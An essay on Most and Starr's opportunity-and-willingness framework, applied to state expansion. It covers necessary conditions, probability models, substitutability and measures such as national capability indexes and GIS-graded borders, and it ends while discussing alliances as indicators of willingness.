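# Opportunity and willingness as separate conditions for state expansion

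## What opportunity and willingness mean

The opportunity and willingness framework is a way of sorting the causes of what states do. It is based on the claim that a state acts only when it is able to act and its leaders choose to. The American political scientists Harvey Starr and Benjamin Most developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to study war.

Unequal power between neighbours is not enough to cause war. The United States is far stronger than Canada and shares a very long land border with it, yet the two are at peace. Özpek (2018), in *Savaşların Açıklanmasında “Fırsat ve İsteklilik” Ön Kuramsal Çerçevesi ve Kullanım Alanları*, a Turkish review of the framework, cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke's explanation that the border and the imbalance give the two countries the opportunity for war, but neither has the will to fight one. Most and Starr made the same point about North America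 as a whole. The United States is also stronger than Mexico, and by their account it has fought neither neighbour since the Mexican civil war.

Most and Starr used this seemingly obvious distinction to criticise the big theories of international politics. They thought each theory treated a favourite condition, such as an imbalance of power, as both necessary and sufficient for war. If an imbalance of power were sufficient, it would be hard to explain why the United States is at peace with Canada, its much weaker neighbour.

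### From the Sprouts to Starr

The idea has roots in the work of Harold and Margaret Sprout, who wrote from the 1950s to the early 1970s. They analysed politics through what later writers call the ecological triad: an actor, its environment, and the relation between the two. The Sprouts argued against environmental determinism, the view that conditions such as climate and terrain determine what people do. They accepted that surroundings influence people and that a species which fails to adapt dies out. But people also learn how their surroundings work and invent tools that change them.

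The Sprouts used "environment" broadly. A university student's environment includes the teachers, secretaries and rules as well as the library and laboratories. People and their environment also influence each other. Cars unintentionally created smog and traffic, and people then had to make decisions in an environment that included both.

Most and Starr drew from this the idea that a decision depends on a person's surroundings and on how that person perceives and learns about them. Starr set out the two terms in a 1978 article, *"Opportunity" and "Willingness" as Ordering Concepts in the Study of War*, and he and Most explained them more fully in their 1989 book, *Inquiry, Logic and International Politics*. Roughly, the book uses opportunity for the large-scale conditions around a state and willingness for what goes on among the people who decide.

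### The menu

Most and Starr explain opportunity and willingness with the example of a restaurant. Russett (1972) had used a version of it in *No Clear and Present Danger*, a sceptical look at the American entry into the Second World War. Russett writes that a diner's order depends on hunger, taste and money, but also on what the menu offers. A pizza house with dozens of varieties is not much use to someone who dislikes pizza. Russett wanted to separate the process of choosing from the set of choices, and complained that scholars had focused too much on the process. In Russett's account, Americans and Japanese both had few and unattractive options by late 1941, partly because of their own earlier acts.

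Most and Starr draw the same first lesson, that people can order only what is on the menu. They add that some people cannot afford the restaurant at all, so the question of what they would like to eat never comes up. The example also shows why willingness matters, since a diner with plenty of money and a long menu still orders nothing if no dish appeals.

The two versions classify the diner's money differently. Russett lists it with hunger and taste as a fact about the diner, while Most and Starr count it as opportunity. Opportunity can therefore include things that belong to the actor as well as features of the outside world. A state's army, for example, belongs to the state but counts as opportunity because it affects what the state can do rather than what its leaders prefer.

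### Opportunity is wider than capability

Opportunity, then, means the possibilities and constraints that a state's surroundings and resources give it: what it can do. It has two parts.

One part of opportunity is the chance to interact at all. Most and Starr's example is Bolivia and Burma (now Myanmar), which would have great trouble fighting each other however much they wanted to, because they share no border and have hardly any other contact. Özpek compares this with an observation about murder by Lewis Richardson, an early statistician of war. Killers tend to be friends or relatives of their victims, because people who never deal with each other have little to quarrel over. Most and Starr had argued in 1976 that borders lead states to deal with each other, which brings both risks and openings, but do not by themselves produce conflict or cooperation.

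The other part is capability, meaning the resources and skills that an actor can use. A stronger state has more options, and technology can make it possible to act at distances that would otherwise be too great. Most and Starr also included non-material factors. A shared religion or ideology, a form of government, or a seat in an international organisation can make dealings possible that geography alone would not.

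Opportunity, as originally conceived, is broader than capability, though writers often equate the two. A United Nations force that stands between two armies, for example, removes much of their opportunity to fight without changing the strength of either. Capability is a tempting substitute for opportunity because soldiers and steel are easy to count, and the substitution may make little difference for a great power that can reach almost anyone.

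In early 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, and its crew. The United States was far stronger, but Russett judged that it could do nothing to get the crew back. An attack would have doomed the men, and Washington had no benefits to threaten to withdraw because it had long since cut off trade and diplomatic relations. Russett uses the case to show the drawback of relying on threats alone. It also shows that a state can have enormous capability but very little opportunity to do the one thing it wants.

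The difference between capability and opportunity matters for expansion because either can change without the other. A state's economy and army can double, but its opportunity to expand hardly changes if stronger states still protect every territory within reach. Conversely, a state whose army has not grown can gain an opportunity when a neighbour collapses into civil war.

### Willingness, and how it differs from wanting

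Willingness is the readiness of decision makers to choose a given action from those available. In Özpek's account of Most and Starr, it develops in a rough sequence. Leaders perceive their surroundings, form a view of their situation, and use that view to identify alternatives. Then they weigh the advantages and disadvantages, consciously or not, estimating how others will react, and choose. They can make mistakes at any of these steps. Their perception may be fairly accurate, or fear and hostility may have distorted it.

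The political scientist Karl Deutsch noted that governments going to war often announce that they have no choice. Most and Starr treat this announcement as a product of willingness. The leaders had other options but had already ruled them out based on their own perceptions and calculations, which makes war psychologically comfortable to choose.

An episode from Russett's book shows how hard it can be to tell whether a state lacked an option or failed to see it. In November 1941 the US Treasury drafted a bargain with Japan. Japan would pull its forces out of China and Indochina, and the United States would extend a two-billion-dollar credit and withdraw most of its fleet from the Pacific. Roosevelt considered the plan, then dropped it as unrealistic after the Chinese government reacted with alarm. Russett thinks it probably was unrealistic by then, but that something like it might have had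 a chance in 1932 if anyone had been looking. In Most and Starr's terms, the 1932 bargain would naturally count as an opportunity if Japan would really have accepted it, and the failure to notice it would fall under willingness. But nobody can check what Japan would have accepted, so this classification remains uncertain.

Domestic politics also affects willingness. Özpek mentions falling public support for the Vietnam War, which may have made American leaders reluctant to continue it, and pressure from lobbies friendly to Israel or Taiwan. Other states' weapons affect willingness too. In deterrence, a state's ability to make a threat counts as opportunity, while how the other side's leaders judge that threat is part of their willingness. So although the two concepts are distinct, one state's capability can change another state's willingness.

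Willingness to expand is distinct from the desire for territory, though the two are easily confused. Aims are the outcomes an actor wants, whether or not it can or does pursue them. A government may want a lost province back for a hundred years but be unwilling to take it because it decides each year that the losses would be too great. Leaders who don't want land for its own sake may still be willing to seize a strip of it for safety, because they think the present border is indefensible.

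Behaviour is what the state actually does, and it is usually the only one of the three that outsiders can observe directly. Most and Starr compare this to two cars with very different engines driving through a city at the same speed. An onlooker cannot tell from the speed which engine is bigger, because having a big engine is not the same as using it. Nor can the onlooker tell what the drivers want, since one may be content at that speed while the other wants to go faster but is worried about the police. Similarly, a state that does nothing may be weak, satisfied or cautious, and an observer who infers its willingness directly from its conduct has assumed the answer. Any test therefore needs separate measures of each condition.

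### Why Most and Starr call it a pre-theory

Most and Starr call this a pre-theory, not a theory of war. The term is associated with the political scientist James Rosenau, who compared theorising to construction, where someone has to turn raw material into bricks and planks before anyone can build. The same bricks can go into a house or a factory, and a house can also be built of stone. A pre-theory gives researchers standard materials, so that people who study different causes can at least compare their results. Kjell Goldmann, writing about the uses of theory in foreign policy analysis, describes pre-theory as "eclectic frameworks of analysis". Ohlson (2008), in *Understanding Causes of War and Peace*, lists opportunity and willingness among the field's "meta-level concepts", close to the Sprouts' pair of environment and entity.

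Most and Starr ask whether a factor such as the balance of power or the type of regime changes what a state can do or what its leaders are ready to choose. They do not single out any such factor as the cause of war. Stephen Walt advised students to carry the various theories around like tools in a bag, and Özpek, borrowing the image, writes that opportunity and willingness is meant to be the bag.

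A scholar who thinks states fight over oil and one who thinks they fight over honour can both use the framework, but it will not settle their argument. Some factors are also hard to assign to one condition. Most and Starr's survey of the literature, as Özpek reports it, places research on alliances under opportunity. Yet Siverson and Starr (1990), in *Opportunity, willingness, and the diffusion of war*, used alliances as their indicator of willingness and borders as their indicator of opportunity. Form of government can create opportunity by opening channels between states, but Özpek's doctoral work treats it as shaping willingness. Anarchy, the absence of any government above states, belongs to both conditions because it leaves war permanently possible and gives leaders reasons for fear.

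If every cause fits under either opportunity or willingness, then no discovery about a particular cause can count against the framework. An action taken when one of the two conditions was plainly absent could count against it, but only if the researcher had decided beforehand which facts belong under which heading. The distinction can still be useful, but the framework predicts very little on its own, and whoever applies it has to supply most of the content.

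### From war to expansion

War is in the title of Starr's 1978 paper and was still the main subject in 1989. Starr (1991), in *Opportunity and Willingness and the Nexus Between Internal and External Conflict*, later applied the two concepts to revolution and collective violence inside states. Özpek describes a study by Atsushi Tago of why governments join American-led military coalitions. In that study, opportunity is military strength and nearness to the theatre, and willingness is shared culture and worry about the alliance with Washington. Applying the framework to expansion is another such extension, and it needs its own definition and some care.

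Expansion here means an increase in the territory, people or foreign affairs that a state controls or seeks to control. It can happen without war, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, and many wars leave borders unchanged. The definition includes failed attempts because it covers what a state "seeks to control". A state needs far less opportunity to try to seize a province than to take and hold it.

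The other difference is whose willingness counts. Soviet troops marched into Hungary in 1956 and into Czechoslovakia in 1968, but a standard list of wars compiled by David Singer and Melvin Small includes only the first invasion. Most and Starr's explanation is that the Hungarians were willing to fight and the Czechoslovaks were not. They say the same of the American interventions in Vietnam, which counts as a war, and in the Dominican Republic in 1965, which does not. A war requires both sides to be willing to fight, but a state can take control of a neighbour that is unwilling to fight. The Soviet Union reasserted its control over both countries, arguably more easily in Czechoslovakia. For expansion, the willingness that matters is the expanding state's. The target's readiness to resist affects what that state can do and the losses its leaders expect.

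## Why expansion needs both conditions

Opportunity and willingness are each a necessary condition for expansion, meaning that a state lacking either one does not expand. This holds even if its leaders are eager but have no opportunity, or if it has a large army but its leaders are unwilling.

This leaves open whether a state with both opportunity and willingness will expand. A theorist could make the stronger claim that the two conditions are jointly sufficient, meaning that together they guarantee expansion, though neither does alone. That claim changes only the last row of this table.

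| Opportunity | Willingness | If each is necessary | If the two also suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No expansion | No expansion |
| Present | Absent | No expansion | No expansion |
| Absent | Present | No expansion | No expansion |
| Present | Present | Expansion possible | Expansion certain |

Because opportunity and willingness are both necessary for expansion, a historian can infer that any state that expanded had both, and a forecaster can rule out expansion when either is missing. The forecaster can predict that a state will expand only if the two conditions together are also sufficient.

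Most and Starr's argument from the peace between Canada and the United States requires only that opportunity and willingness each be necessary. *Opportunity, Willingness and Political Uncertainty* (Cioffi-Revilla and Starr, 1995) traces all political behaviour to "two fundamental, necessary conditions", the opportunity to act and the willingness to do so. It names no third cause, so it comes close to claiming that the two are jointly sufficient, though it also assumes that both conditions arise with some probability and never with certainty.

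Treating opportunity and willingness as jointly sufficient for expansion is a reasonable simplification if expansion means an attempt to take territory, but a poor one if it means lasting control. If a government can send troops over a border and is ready to give the order, an attempt follows almost by definition, unless the ruler dies before giving the order or the order never reaches the troops. The attempt may still fail, because the troops may get lost or the defenders may fight better than expected. A theorist could define "opportunity" to include everything that success requires, but then no failed invasion could count against the theory, because any failure would show that the opportunity was missing.

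Calling opportunity a necessary condition can sound like a truism, since a state can't do what it is unable to do. A necessary condition also explains little if nearly every case meets it. Having a population, for example, is necessary for expansion but doesn't explain it, because every state has one. Opportunity explains similarly little about a great power that can always reach some weak neighbour, so changes in willingness have to explain why it expands in one decade and not in the next. Opportunity explains much more about a small state among stronger ones, because such a state rarely has it.

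The claim that expansion requires willingness is also hard to apply in some cases. In 1931 Japanese army officers staged an explosion on a railway near Mukden, in Manchuria, and used it as a pretext to seize the region without approval from the government in Tokyo. Willingness was still present if the officers count as the decision makers, which seems fair because they chose to act. But a researcher who measured willingness from cabinet minutes would record expansion without willingness.

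### Why a necessary condition is not a correlation

Even if expansion requires capability, more capability does not necessarily bring more expansion. People often mistake the requirement for a correlation between the two.

Starr and the political scientist Gary Goertz edited *Necessary Conditions* (2003), a book about this kind of confusion. In a review of the book, Schneider (2008) reports that Goertz found more than 150 necessary-condition claims in about three decades of social science. Many scholars who made such claims then tested them with tools designed for correlations. Schneider quotes the book's warning that "necessary condition does not equal correlation" and illustrates it with wealth and democracy. The claim "Rich countries are democratic" rules out rich dictatorships but allows any number of poor democracies, whereas a poor democracy is evidence against the claim "The richer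 a country, the more democratic it is."

The same contrast between correlation and necessity applies to expansion. On a graph with opportunity on the horizontal axis and expansion on the vertical axis, states cluster around a rising line if the two are correlated. If opportunity is necessary, states fill a triangle that leaves the upper left corner empty, because those with little opportunity can expand only a little, while those with a lot may expand a lot, a little or not at all. A strong state that doesn't expand is far from the line but inside the triangle, so it is consistent with opportunity being necessary.

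Opportunity can be necessary for expansion and still correlate only weakly with it. In an invented example of 100 states over a decade, 60 have no opportunity and none of them expands. The other 40 have opportunity, and four of them expand. Opportunity is necessary here, since all four expanders had it. But the standard correlation for a two-by-two table, which runs from −1 to 1, is only 0.25, because 36 states had opportunity and did not expand. A researcher who looked only at the correlation might conclude that opportunity hardly matters.

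A correlation can also be strong when a condition is not strictly necessary. Suppose that 35 of the 40 states with opportunity expand, and so do five of the 60 without it. The correlation is now 0.79, but those five states could not have expanded if opportunity were strictly necessary.

Schneider thinks the book's most forceful point is that states with neither opportunity nor expansion should not affect a test of whether opportunity is necessary for expansion, although standard measures of association count them. Adding 900 tiny, isolated states of this kind to the first example would raise the correlation from 0.25 to 0.31. Yet the expanding states, the only ones that could show opportunity to be unnecessary, would be the same as before.

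Most and Starr concluded from this that a researcher testing whether opportunity is necessary for expansion should select only cases of expansion and check whether each state had opportunity. This contradicts the usual advice to graduate students never to choose cases by their outcome. The method cannot show whether a necessary condition is trivial, since every expanding state also had a population. Nor can it test whether opportunity and willingness are together sufficient, which requires examining states that had both but did not expand.

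Historians who study a single case have no such collection to check. As Schneider points out, their claims of necessity depend on counterfactuals, judgements about what would have happened without the condition. Calling Russia's readiness to sell necessary for the American purchase of Alaska means that the United States would not have acquired it otherwise. That is plausible, but it rests on a different kind of evidence from a table of a hundred states.

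Schneider also raises the difficulty that the logic of necessity is simplest when a state either has opportunity or lacks it, while most measures of capability are continuous. No particular number of soldiers separates states that can expand from states that cannot. The book only partly solves this problem. Goertz and Starr allow versions of necessity for continuous data, and also probabilistic versions, in which expansion without the condition is rare instead of impossible. These versions are more realistic, but a few exceptions no longer refute the claim, so a researcher has to decide in advance how many would.

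### Multiplying the two conditions

Probabilities are useful here because nobody knows whether a state will have an opportunity to expand next year or what its leaders will choose. Cioffi-Revilla, in *Politics and Uncertainty* (1998), argues that political outcomes are neither predetermined nor impossible, so their probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The book traces this uncertainty to people's decisions and to chance events beyond any actor's control. In contrast, Lewis Richardson's model of conflict assumes that each side reacts automatically to the other and that leaders do not "stop to think". A theory that derives expansion from capability alone also leaves out leaders' decisions.

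The probability form follows from necessity in a few steps. Every expansion is a case in which the state had opportunity, its leaders were willing, and it expanded. By the ordinary multiplication rule, the probability of all three is the probability of opportunity, times the probability of willingness among cases with opportunity, times the probability of expansion among cases with both. If the two conditions suffice, the last number is 1 and drops out:

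P(expansion) = P(opportunity) × P(willingness given opportunity)

If opportunity and willingness are not enough to guarantee expansion, the product of their probabilities is an upper limit on the probability of expansion. For instance, if only half of the states with both conditions expand, the true probability is half the product.

Suppose a state's probability of having an opportunity to expand rises from 0.2 to 0.8, perhaps because a neighbour's army collapses. If the probability that it is willing to expand is 0.05, the probability of expansion rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If the probability that it is willing is 0.6, the probability of expansion rises from 0.12 to 0.48. The risk quadruples in both cases, but it increases by 3 percentage points in the first and 36 in the second, so a neighbour cannot judge the danger from the relative increase alone.

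In this formula, the effect of changing one condition is proportional to the level of the other. If opportunity is 0.8 and willingness is 0.2, the probability of expansion is 0.16. Cutting opportunity by 0.1 lowers it to 0.14, while cutting willingness by 0.1 lowers it to 0.08. So a neighbour that can reduce either condition by the same number of points does more to prevent expansion by reducing the lower one. In practice, the two are not equally easy to reduce, and it may be much easier to fortify a border than to change the minds of a foreign cabinet.

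The formula uses the probability that a state is willing given that it has an opportunity, which can differ from the share of all states that are willing. Suppose half of all states have an opportunity to expand and 30 percent of all states are willing. Multiplying the two gives 0.15. But some states have an opportunity because they wanted to expand and built an army to do it, so willingness may be more common among states with an opportunity. If 50 percent of those states are willing and 10 percent of the others are, the share of all states that are willing is still 30 percent, but the probability of expansion is 0.25. The earlier example held willingness fixed while opportunity grew. If growing capability also makes leaders more willing, the risk more than quadruples.

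Multiplying the two conditions differs from the usual practice of adding up causes, where plenty of one makes up for a lack of another. A state with opportunity of 0.8 and willingness of zero would score 0.4 if the two were averaged, but it scores zero when they are multiplied. *Chapter 2 Theory*, from an online book on necessary condition analysis, describes a necessary factor as one that "cannot be compensated for", and adds that a factor that seems unimportant in an additive theory can still be necessary. Willingness could look unimportant in a sample where nearly every leader was willing, because a condition that hardly varies cannot explain much of the variation in expansion.

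### Several routes to the same condition

A state that cannot conquer a province may be able to buy it, or to persuade its ruler to accept protection. Substitutability means that different means can supply the same condition or serve the same end. Most and Starr developed the idea in a 1984 article in *World Politics*. Cioffi-Revilla and Starr included it in their formal theory by assuming that opportunity and willingness can each come about in several uncertain ways, any of which can replace another.

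The theory has two levels. Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, describe such structures with the logical terms AND and OR. At the main level, expansion requires opportunity AND willingness. At the level below, a state has opportunity if it has one route OR another, so any one route is sufficient for opportunity and no particular route is necessary. A state that can no longer conquer may therefore still have the opportunity to expand, unless it has lost every other route too.

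Suppose a state has three possible routes to expansion (conquest, purchase and a treaty of protection), and each is open with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. The state lacks opportunity only if all three are closed, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, so the probability of opportunity is 1 − 0.343 = 0.657. If a rival permanently closes one of the three routes, the probability of opportunity falls to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which is a drop of less than a quarter of its previous value.

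If three independent conditions each have a probability of 0.3, the probability of expansion is 0.657 when any one of them is enough, but only 0.027 when the state needs all three. Cioffi-Revilla and Starr call political behaviour "strongly nonlinear", and this arithmetic is one way to see why. They also compare the real political world with an imaginary one that has the opposite causal structure. In a simple version of that world, either opportunity or willingness would be enough for expansion. If the two were independent, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, a state there would have a 0.24 probability of expanding, compared with 0.01 when it needs both.

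Having several routes to expansion makes a state's opportunity harder for others to remove. Goertz and Mahoney illustrate this redundancy with an example from Cioffi-Revilla's work on politics and uncertainty. The United States keeps nuclear weapons on aircraft, on land and in submarines so that it could still strike back after losing one or two of the three. This protection depends on the routes failing independently. If one great power guarantees the borders, sales and treaties of the whole region, the three routes to expansion open and close together, and treating them as independent would put the probability of opportunity at 0.657 when it is only 0.3.

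Willingness also has alternative sources. Leaders may become willing to seize a province because they fear an attack through it, want its mines or hope to win an election. If each motive independently has a 0.1 probability of being strong enough to make them willing, the probability of willingness is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Reassuring the leaders about their security removes only the first motive, which lowers the probability to 0.19.

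Leaders may be willing to use one route and not another, which complicates the calculation. As before, conquest, purchase and treaty each have a 0.3 probability of being open. If the probability that leaders would use an open route is only 0.05 for conquest but 0.6 for each peaceful route, and everything is independent, the probability that they expand by at least one route is about 0.34. Blocking conquest lowers it only to 0.33, while blocking purchase lowers it to 0.19. A defence against conquest does little here because the leaders would probably not have attacked anyway. The product formula can therefore safely use a single willingness figure only when leaders are about equally ready to use every route.

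Substitutability can also make expansion less likely, because a government can pursue the same end by other means. A government that fears its neighbour might take a buffer zone, buy weapons or find an ally to make itself safer. It may therefore have the opportunity to expand and a strong reason to want more security, yet be unwilling to expand because an alliance is cheaper.

Starr (2000), in *Substitutability in Foreign Policy*, discusses the problems this creates for research design. If a researcher counts only conquests, a state that loses the chance to conquer and buys land instead will seem to have stopped expanding. Similarly, a study of frightened governments may find no link between fear and expansion because half of them chose alliances instead. The definition of expansion used here avoids the first problem because it includes purchases and control over foreign affairs, but the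 second problem remains.

### Nice laws

Necessity and substitutability both make it unlikely that any simple rule about power and expansion holds everywhere. Most and Starr argued that political scientists should still look for laws, but for what they called "nice laws", which hold only under stated conditions.

Growing opportunity affects expansion mainly when leaders are likely to be willing. In the earlier figures, it raises the probability of expansion from 0.12 to 0.48 among states whose leaders have a 0.6 probability of being willing, but only from 0.01 to 0.04 among states where that probability is 0.05. The rule that states expand more when their opportunities grow is therefore better stated as a law about states with willing leaders.

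A scholar who pools willing and unwilling states gets an estimate of opportunity's effect that fits neither group. If half of the states are willing, opportunity raises the overall probability of expansion from 0.065 to 0.26, an increase of 19.5 percentage points. If only a tenth are willing, it raises the probability from 0.021 to 0.084, an increase of 6.3 points. Two scholars who studied different centuries could therefore report very different effects of opportunity because the share of willing states differed, even if states with the same willingness behaved identically in both.

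Nice laws are also easy to abuse. Whenever a strong state fails to expand, a defender of the law can reply that the state's leaders must have been unwilling, so the law did not apply. If scholars decide whether a law's conditions were met only after seeing the outcome, they can make it fit any case, and it no longer predicts anything.

### What one condition can predict

The two conditions are more useful for ruling out expansion than for predicting it. A forecaster who knows that a state has no opportunity to expand, or that its leaders are unwilling to expand by any route, can rule out expansion regardless of anything else about the state. Evidence that either condition is absent is therefore valuable, but it is hard to obtain because opportunities can appear suddenly and leaders can change their minds or be replaced.

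We learn much less from knowing that one condition is present than from knowing that one is absent. If the probability of opportunity is 0.8 and willingness is unknown, the probability of expansion could be anything from 0 to 0.8. If the probability of opportunity is 0.2, the range is 0 to 0.2. Low opportunity therefore makes expansion unlikely whatever the state's willingness, while high opportunity mostly removes a reason to be confident that the state won't expand.

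Past restraint is also weak evidence that a state lacked an opportunity to expand, especially if its leaders were unlikely to be willing. Suppose a state has a 0.8 probability of having an opportunity and a 0.05 probability of being willing, and that it will expand if both conditions hold. If a decade passes without expansion, an observer should lower the estimate that it had an opportunity only from 0.80 to about 0.79, because the state would very probably not have expanded anyway. If the probability of willingness had been 0.6, the estimate would fall to about 0.62.

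## Measuring capability and motive apart from the outcome

The framework becomes circular if the only evidence that a government was willing to expand is that it did expand. For example, a historian might infer from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 that Saddam Hussein was willing to take Kuwait, and then use that willingness to explain the invasion. If Iraq had not invaded, the same historian could have inferred that Hussein was unwilling, so neither outcome could have counted against the theory.

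The usual reply is that researchers must find evidence of each condition independently of the act they want to explain. In July 1990, the month before Iraq invaded Kuwait, an observer could have judged Iraq's opportunity from its army and the roads to Kuwait City, and its willingness from its war debts and its old claim to Kuwait. If states that score high on both conditions expand no more often than states that score low on one of them, that counts against the framework.

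A state's behaviour can provide independent evidence of its motives if it is separate from the behaviour being explained. Gartzke (2000), in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace*, points out that researchers cannot directly observe how a government ranks possible outcomes, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Gartzke warns that a claim about preferences that merely matches what a state did is "plausible but also tautological". Using a vote or treaty from the year before the action avoids that problem, though it has other problems.

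If a state expands despite a low score for willingness, a defender of the framework can still argue that the score was wrong, so researchers need to know how accurate each indicator is before they see the results.

### Borders and distance

The simplest indicator of opportunity is a shared border, which Siverson and Starr used in their study of how wars spread. Researchers usually record it as a yes or a no. In the data that Gartzke reanalyses, two states count as neighbours if they share a land border or have less than 150 miles of water between them. Anyone can check this on a map, and a border that is decades old can't result from this year's decision to invade.

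It is less clear how to measure distance for states with overseas territories. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, generally measures from a state's mainland, because counting French Guiana would make France a neighbour of Brazil. This is sensible for most purposes, but it misses some opportunities for expansion. Britain, for example, conquered much of India from bases it already held there.

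Distance gives a finer scale than a yes or no, but researchers have to decide which points to measure between. Measuring between capitals can make neighbours seem far apart. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 kilometres apart, but the United States and Mexico shared a long border when they went to war in 1846. Measuring between the nearest points of the two states avoids this problem but gives every pair of neighbours a distance of zero.

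Both methods also assume that the distance is the same in each direction. Pickering adds one-way measures, such as the distance from Tehran to the nearest point in Iraq and from Baghdad to the nearest point in Iran. Baghdad is much closer to the border, so Iraq's government has less ground to cover to reach Iran, but its capital is also easier for Iran to hit. Pickering offers ten measures of distance and argues that the choice among them should depend on the hypothesis. This is reasonable advice if researchers choose a measure before seeing the results each one gives.

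Some scholars prefer the length of the shared border, since a longer border offers more places to cross. Furlong, Gleditsch and Hegre (2006), in *Geographic Opportunity and Neomalthusian Willingness*, assembled border lengths going back to the nineteenth century. But measured length depends on scale, because a surveyor with a shorter ruler follows more of the bends. Lewis Richardson found published figures for the border between Spain and Portugal that ranged from 987 to 1,214 kilometres. Lengths are therefore comparable only if they were all measured at the same scale.

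### How strength falls with distance

A state may be able to reach a place without being strong there. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding described a loss-of-strength gradient, which Pickering quotes as "the further, the weaker". A state is strongest at home and weakens as it operates further away.

Suppose state A has a strength of 100 at home and loses 5 units for every 100 kilometres from home, while state B has a strength of 60 at home. If B is 600 kilometres away, A arrives with a strength of 70 and is stronger than B even on B's own ground. Boulding would say that B is not "unconditionally viable", meaning it survives only if A lets it. If B is 1,000 kilometres away, A arrives with only 50 and B can hold its territory. At that distance, if B loses strength at the same rate as A, the two are equal 900 kilometres from A, and A is stronger everywhere on its side of that point.

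A state can gain opportunity without growing by lowering its gradient. If A builds a railway that cuts its loss to 3 units per 100 kilometres, it reaches B, 1,000 kilometres away, with a strength of 70 instead of 50, and B is no longer safe.

Real numbers for the model are hard to find. An army loses strength at different rates over mountains, plains and sea, and nobody can observe these rates directly. In 1962, Boulding thought that measuring strength was difficult but possible. By 1989, as Pickering notes, he had decided that measuring power was "virtually impossible".

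### Counting national capability

Most researchers measure power, and the online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes the Composite Index of National Capability as the most commonly used measure. The index comes from the Correlates of War project, which has long collected data on wars and states. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers every year from 1816 to 2022 and has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

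To calculate the index, the project averages each state's share of the world total across the six components. For example, a state might have 12 percent of the world's population, 6 percent of its urban population, 9 percent of its soldiers, and 3 percent each of its steel, energy use and military spending. The shares add up to 36 percent, so the state's score is 6 percent, or 0.06.

Because the score is a share, it can fall while the state's army stays the same size if other states grow faster. The average also gives every component the same weight, so an extra 1 percent of the world's people counts as much as an extra 1 percent of its military spending. Steel production was probably a better guide to military power in 1900 than it is now. The project warns that data quality varies widely between states and years. An earlier version listed Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15.2 million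 instead of 1.004 million, and correcting this typing error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

The political scientist Michael Beckley raised a more basic objection in 2018, that the index counts gross resources when a state can use only what is left after it has fed, policed and governed its people. China had a larger economy than Britain in 1840 but lost the First Opium War. As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley proposed multiplying a state's total output by its output per person. If one state has 200 million people who each produce $1,000 a year, and another has 20 million who each produce $10,000, their economies are the same size. The second state scores ten times higher on Beckley's measure, because far less of its output goes on keeping people alive. The correction seems to go in the right direction, but the argument doesn't show that the factor should be exactly ten.

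Both measures describe one state, but an opportunity to expand depends on at least two. Researchers often use a ratio of the two states' scores, which accounts for a target that is small or poor but not for one in disorder. In 1977 Somalia invaded Ethiopia, which had several times its population but had been weakened by revolution and regional revolts. Ethiopia's population and energy use would have reflected little of this disorder. A ratio also leaves out any third state that might protect the target.

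### Grading borders by computer

In *The Analysis of Geopolitics*, Starr (1996) sought a better measure of borders than whether one existed, how many a state had or how long they were. Starr used a geographic information system, which is software that stores data by location. A grant summary from the National Science Foundation describes two indexes built from a digital map of the world. One grades how easily people can cross each stretch of border, which represents opportunity. The other grades how important, or salient, that stretch is, which represents willingness. A border that scores high on both is called a "Vital Border".

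*The 'Nature' of Contiguous Borders* (Starr and Thomas, 2002) graded 301 land borders on two indices. The first uses roads, railways and the steepness of the ground. The second uses population centres, airports, military camps, oil wells, power plants, factories and similar features near the border. Each stretch of border gets one of four grades on each index, and a weighted average gives the border's overall score. If the grades run from 1 to 4 and half of a border has grade 1, 30 percent has grade 2 and 20 percent has grade 4, its average is 1.9.

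*Determining the Utility of GIS in Border Disputes* (Baker, 2015) uses a simplified version of this counting. Baker drew a band five kilometres wide around each road, railway and waterway near the border between Sudan and South Sudan, then counted how many bands overlapped at each place. A place within the bands of one road, one railway and one river would score 3 for opportunity. Baker scored willingness in the same way, with ten-kilometre bands around settlements, airfields, mineral deposits and power plants.

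Measuring how easily a border can be crossed is more informative than recording only whether two states share one, because a border across a plain full of roads differs greatly from one along a mountain ridge. But easy crossing helps trade as well as invasion. According to Baker, Karl Deutsch expected borders that are important and easy to cross to be peaceful because the two societies depend on each other, while the political scientist John Vasquez expected them to be the most violent. Starr and Thomas expected the most conflict at borders between the extremes of importance and ease of crossing. Ease of crossing therefore measures the opportunity for any kind of interaction, which is only one part of the opportunity to conquer.

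The grades also apply to both sides at once. Either state can use a road that connects them, so a researcher needs to add a measure of each state's capability to learn which of them has the opportunity to expand. Salience has the same limitation, since an oil field beside the border is valuable to both governments. Salience also describes the land and not the willingness of the people who decide. A government may care more about a shrine or an old battlefield, neither of which the map lists, than about a power station.

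### Inferring opportunity from long peace

Clark and Regan (2003), in *Opportunities to Fight*, treat opportunity as a variable that nobody can observe directly. They estimate it with a split-population model, a statistical method based on the assumption that some members of a group will never experience the event being studied. Medical researchers use similar models to separate patients who are cured from patients who have not relapsed yet.

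The method works because the two groups produce different patterns over time. Suppose only 30 of 100 pairs of states have the opportunity to fight, and each of these has a 10 percent chance per year of a first fight. About 20 pairs will have fought after ten years and 29 after thirty, and the total can never pass 30. If all 100 pairs had the opportunity, and a lower yearly chance of a first fight still produced about 20 fights in the first decade, about 48 pairs would have fought after thirty years. An early levelling off is therefore evidence that many pairs had no opportunity.

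This method avoids assuming that every peaceful pair could have fought. But its estimate of opportunity comes partly from the fights themselves, so it only partly answers the objection about circularity. A pair of states that could fight but never wants to also looks the same in the data as a pair that cannot. To tell the two apart, researchers have to decide in advance which facts, such as distance or form of government, affect opportunity and which affect willingness.

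### Alliances, votes and claims

Willingness is harder to measure than opportunity, and Furlong and colleagues call it "a somewhat more elusive concept". Siverson and Starr used alliances as their measure. When a state's ally goes to war, the state comes under pressure to join, so an alliance is a plausible sign of willingness to enter that war. It is a much weaker sign of willingness to expand, because a state can seize a province without an ally, and many states with allies never take any territory.

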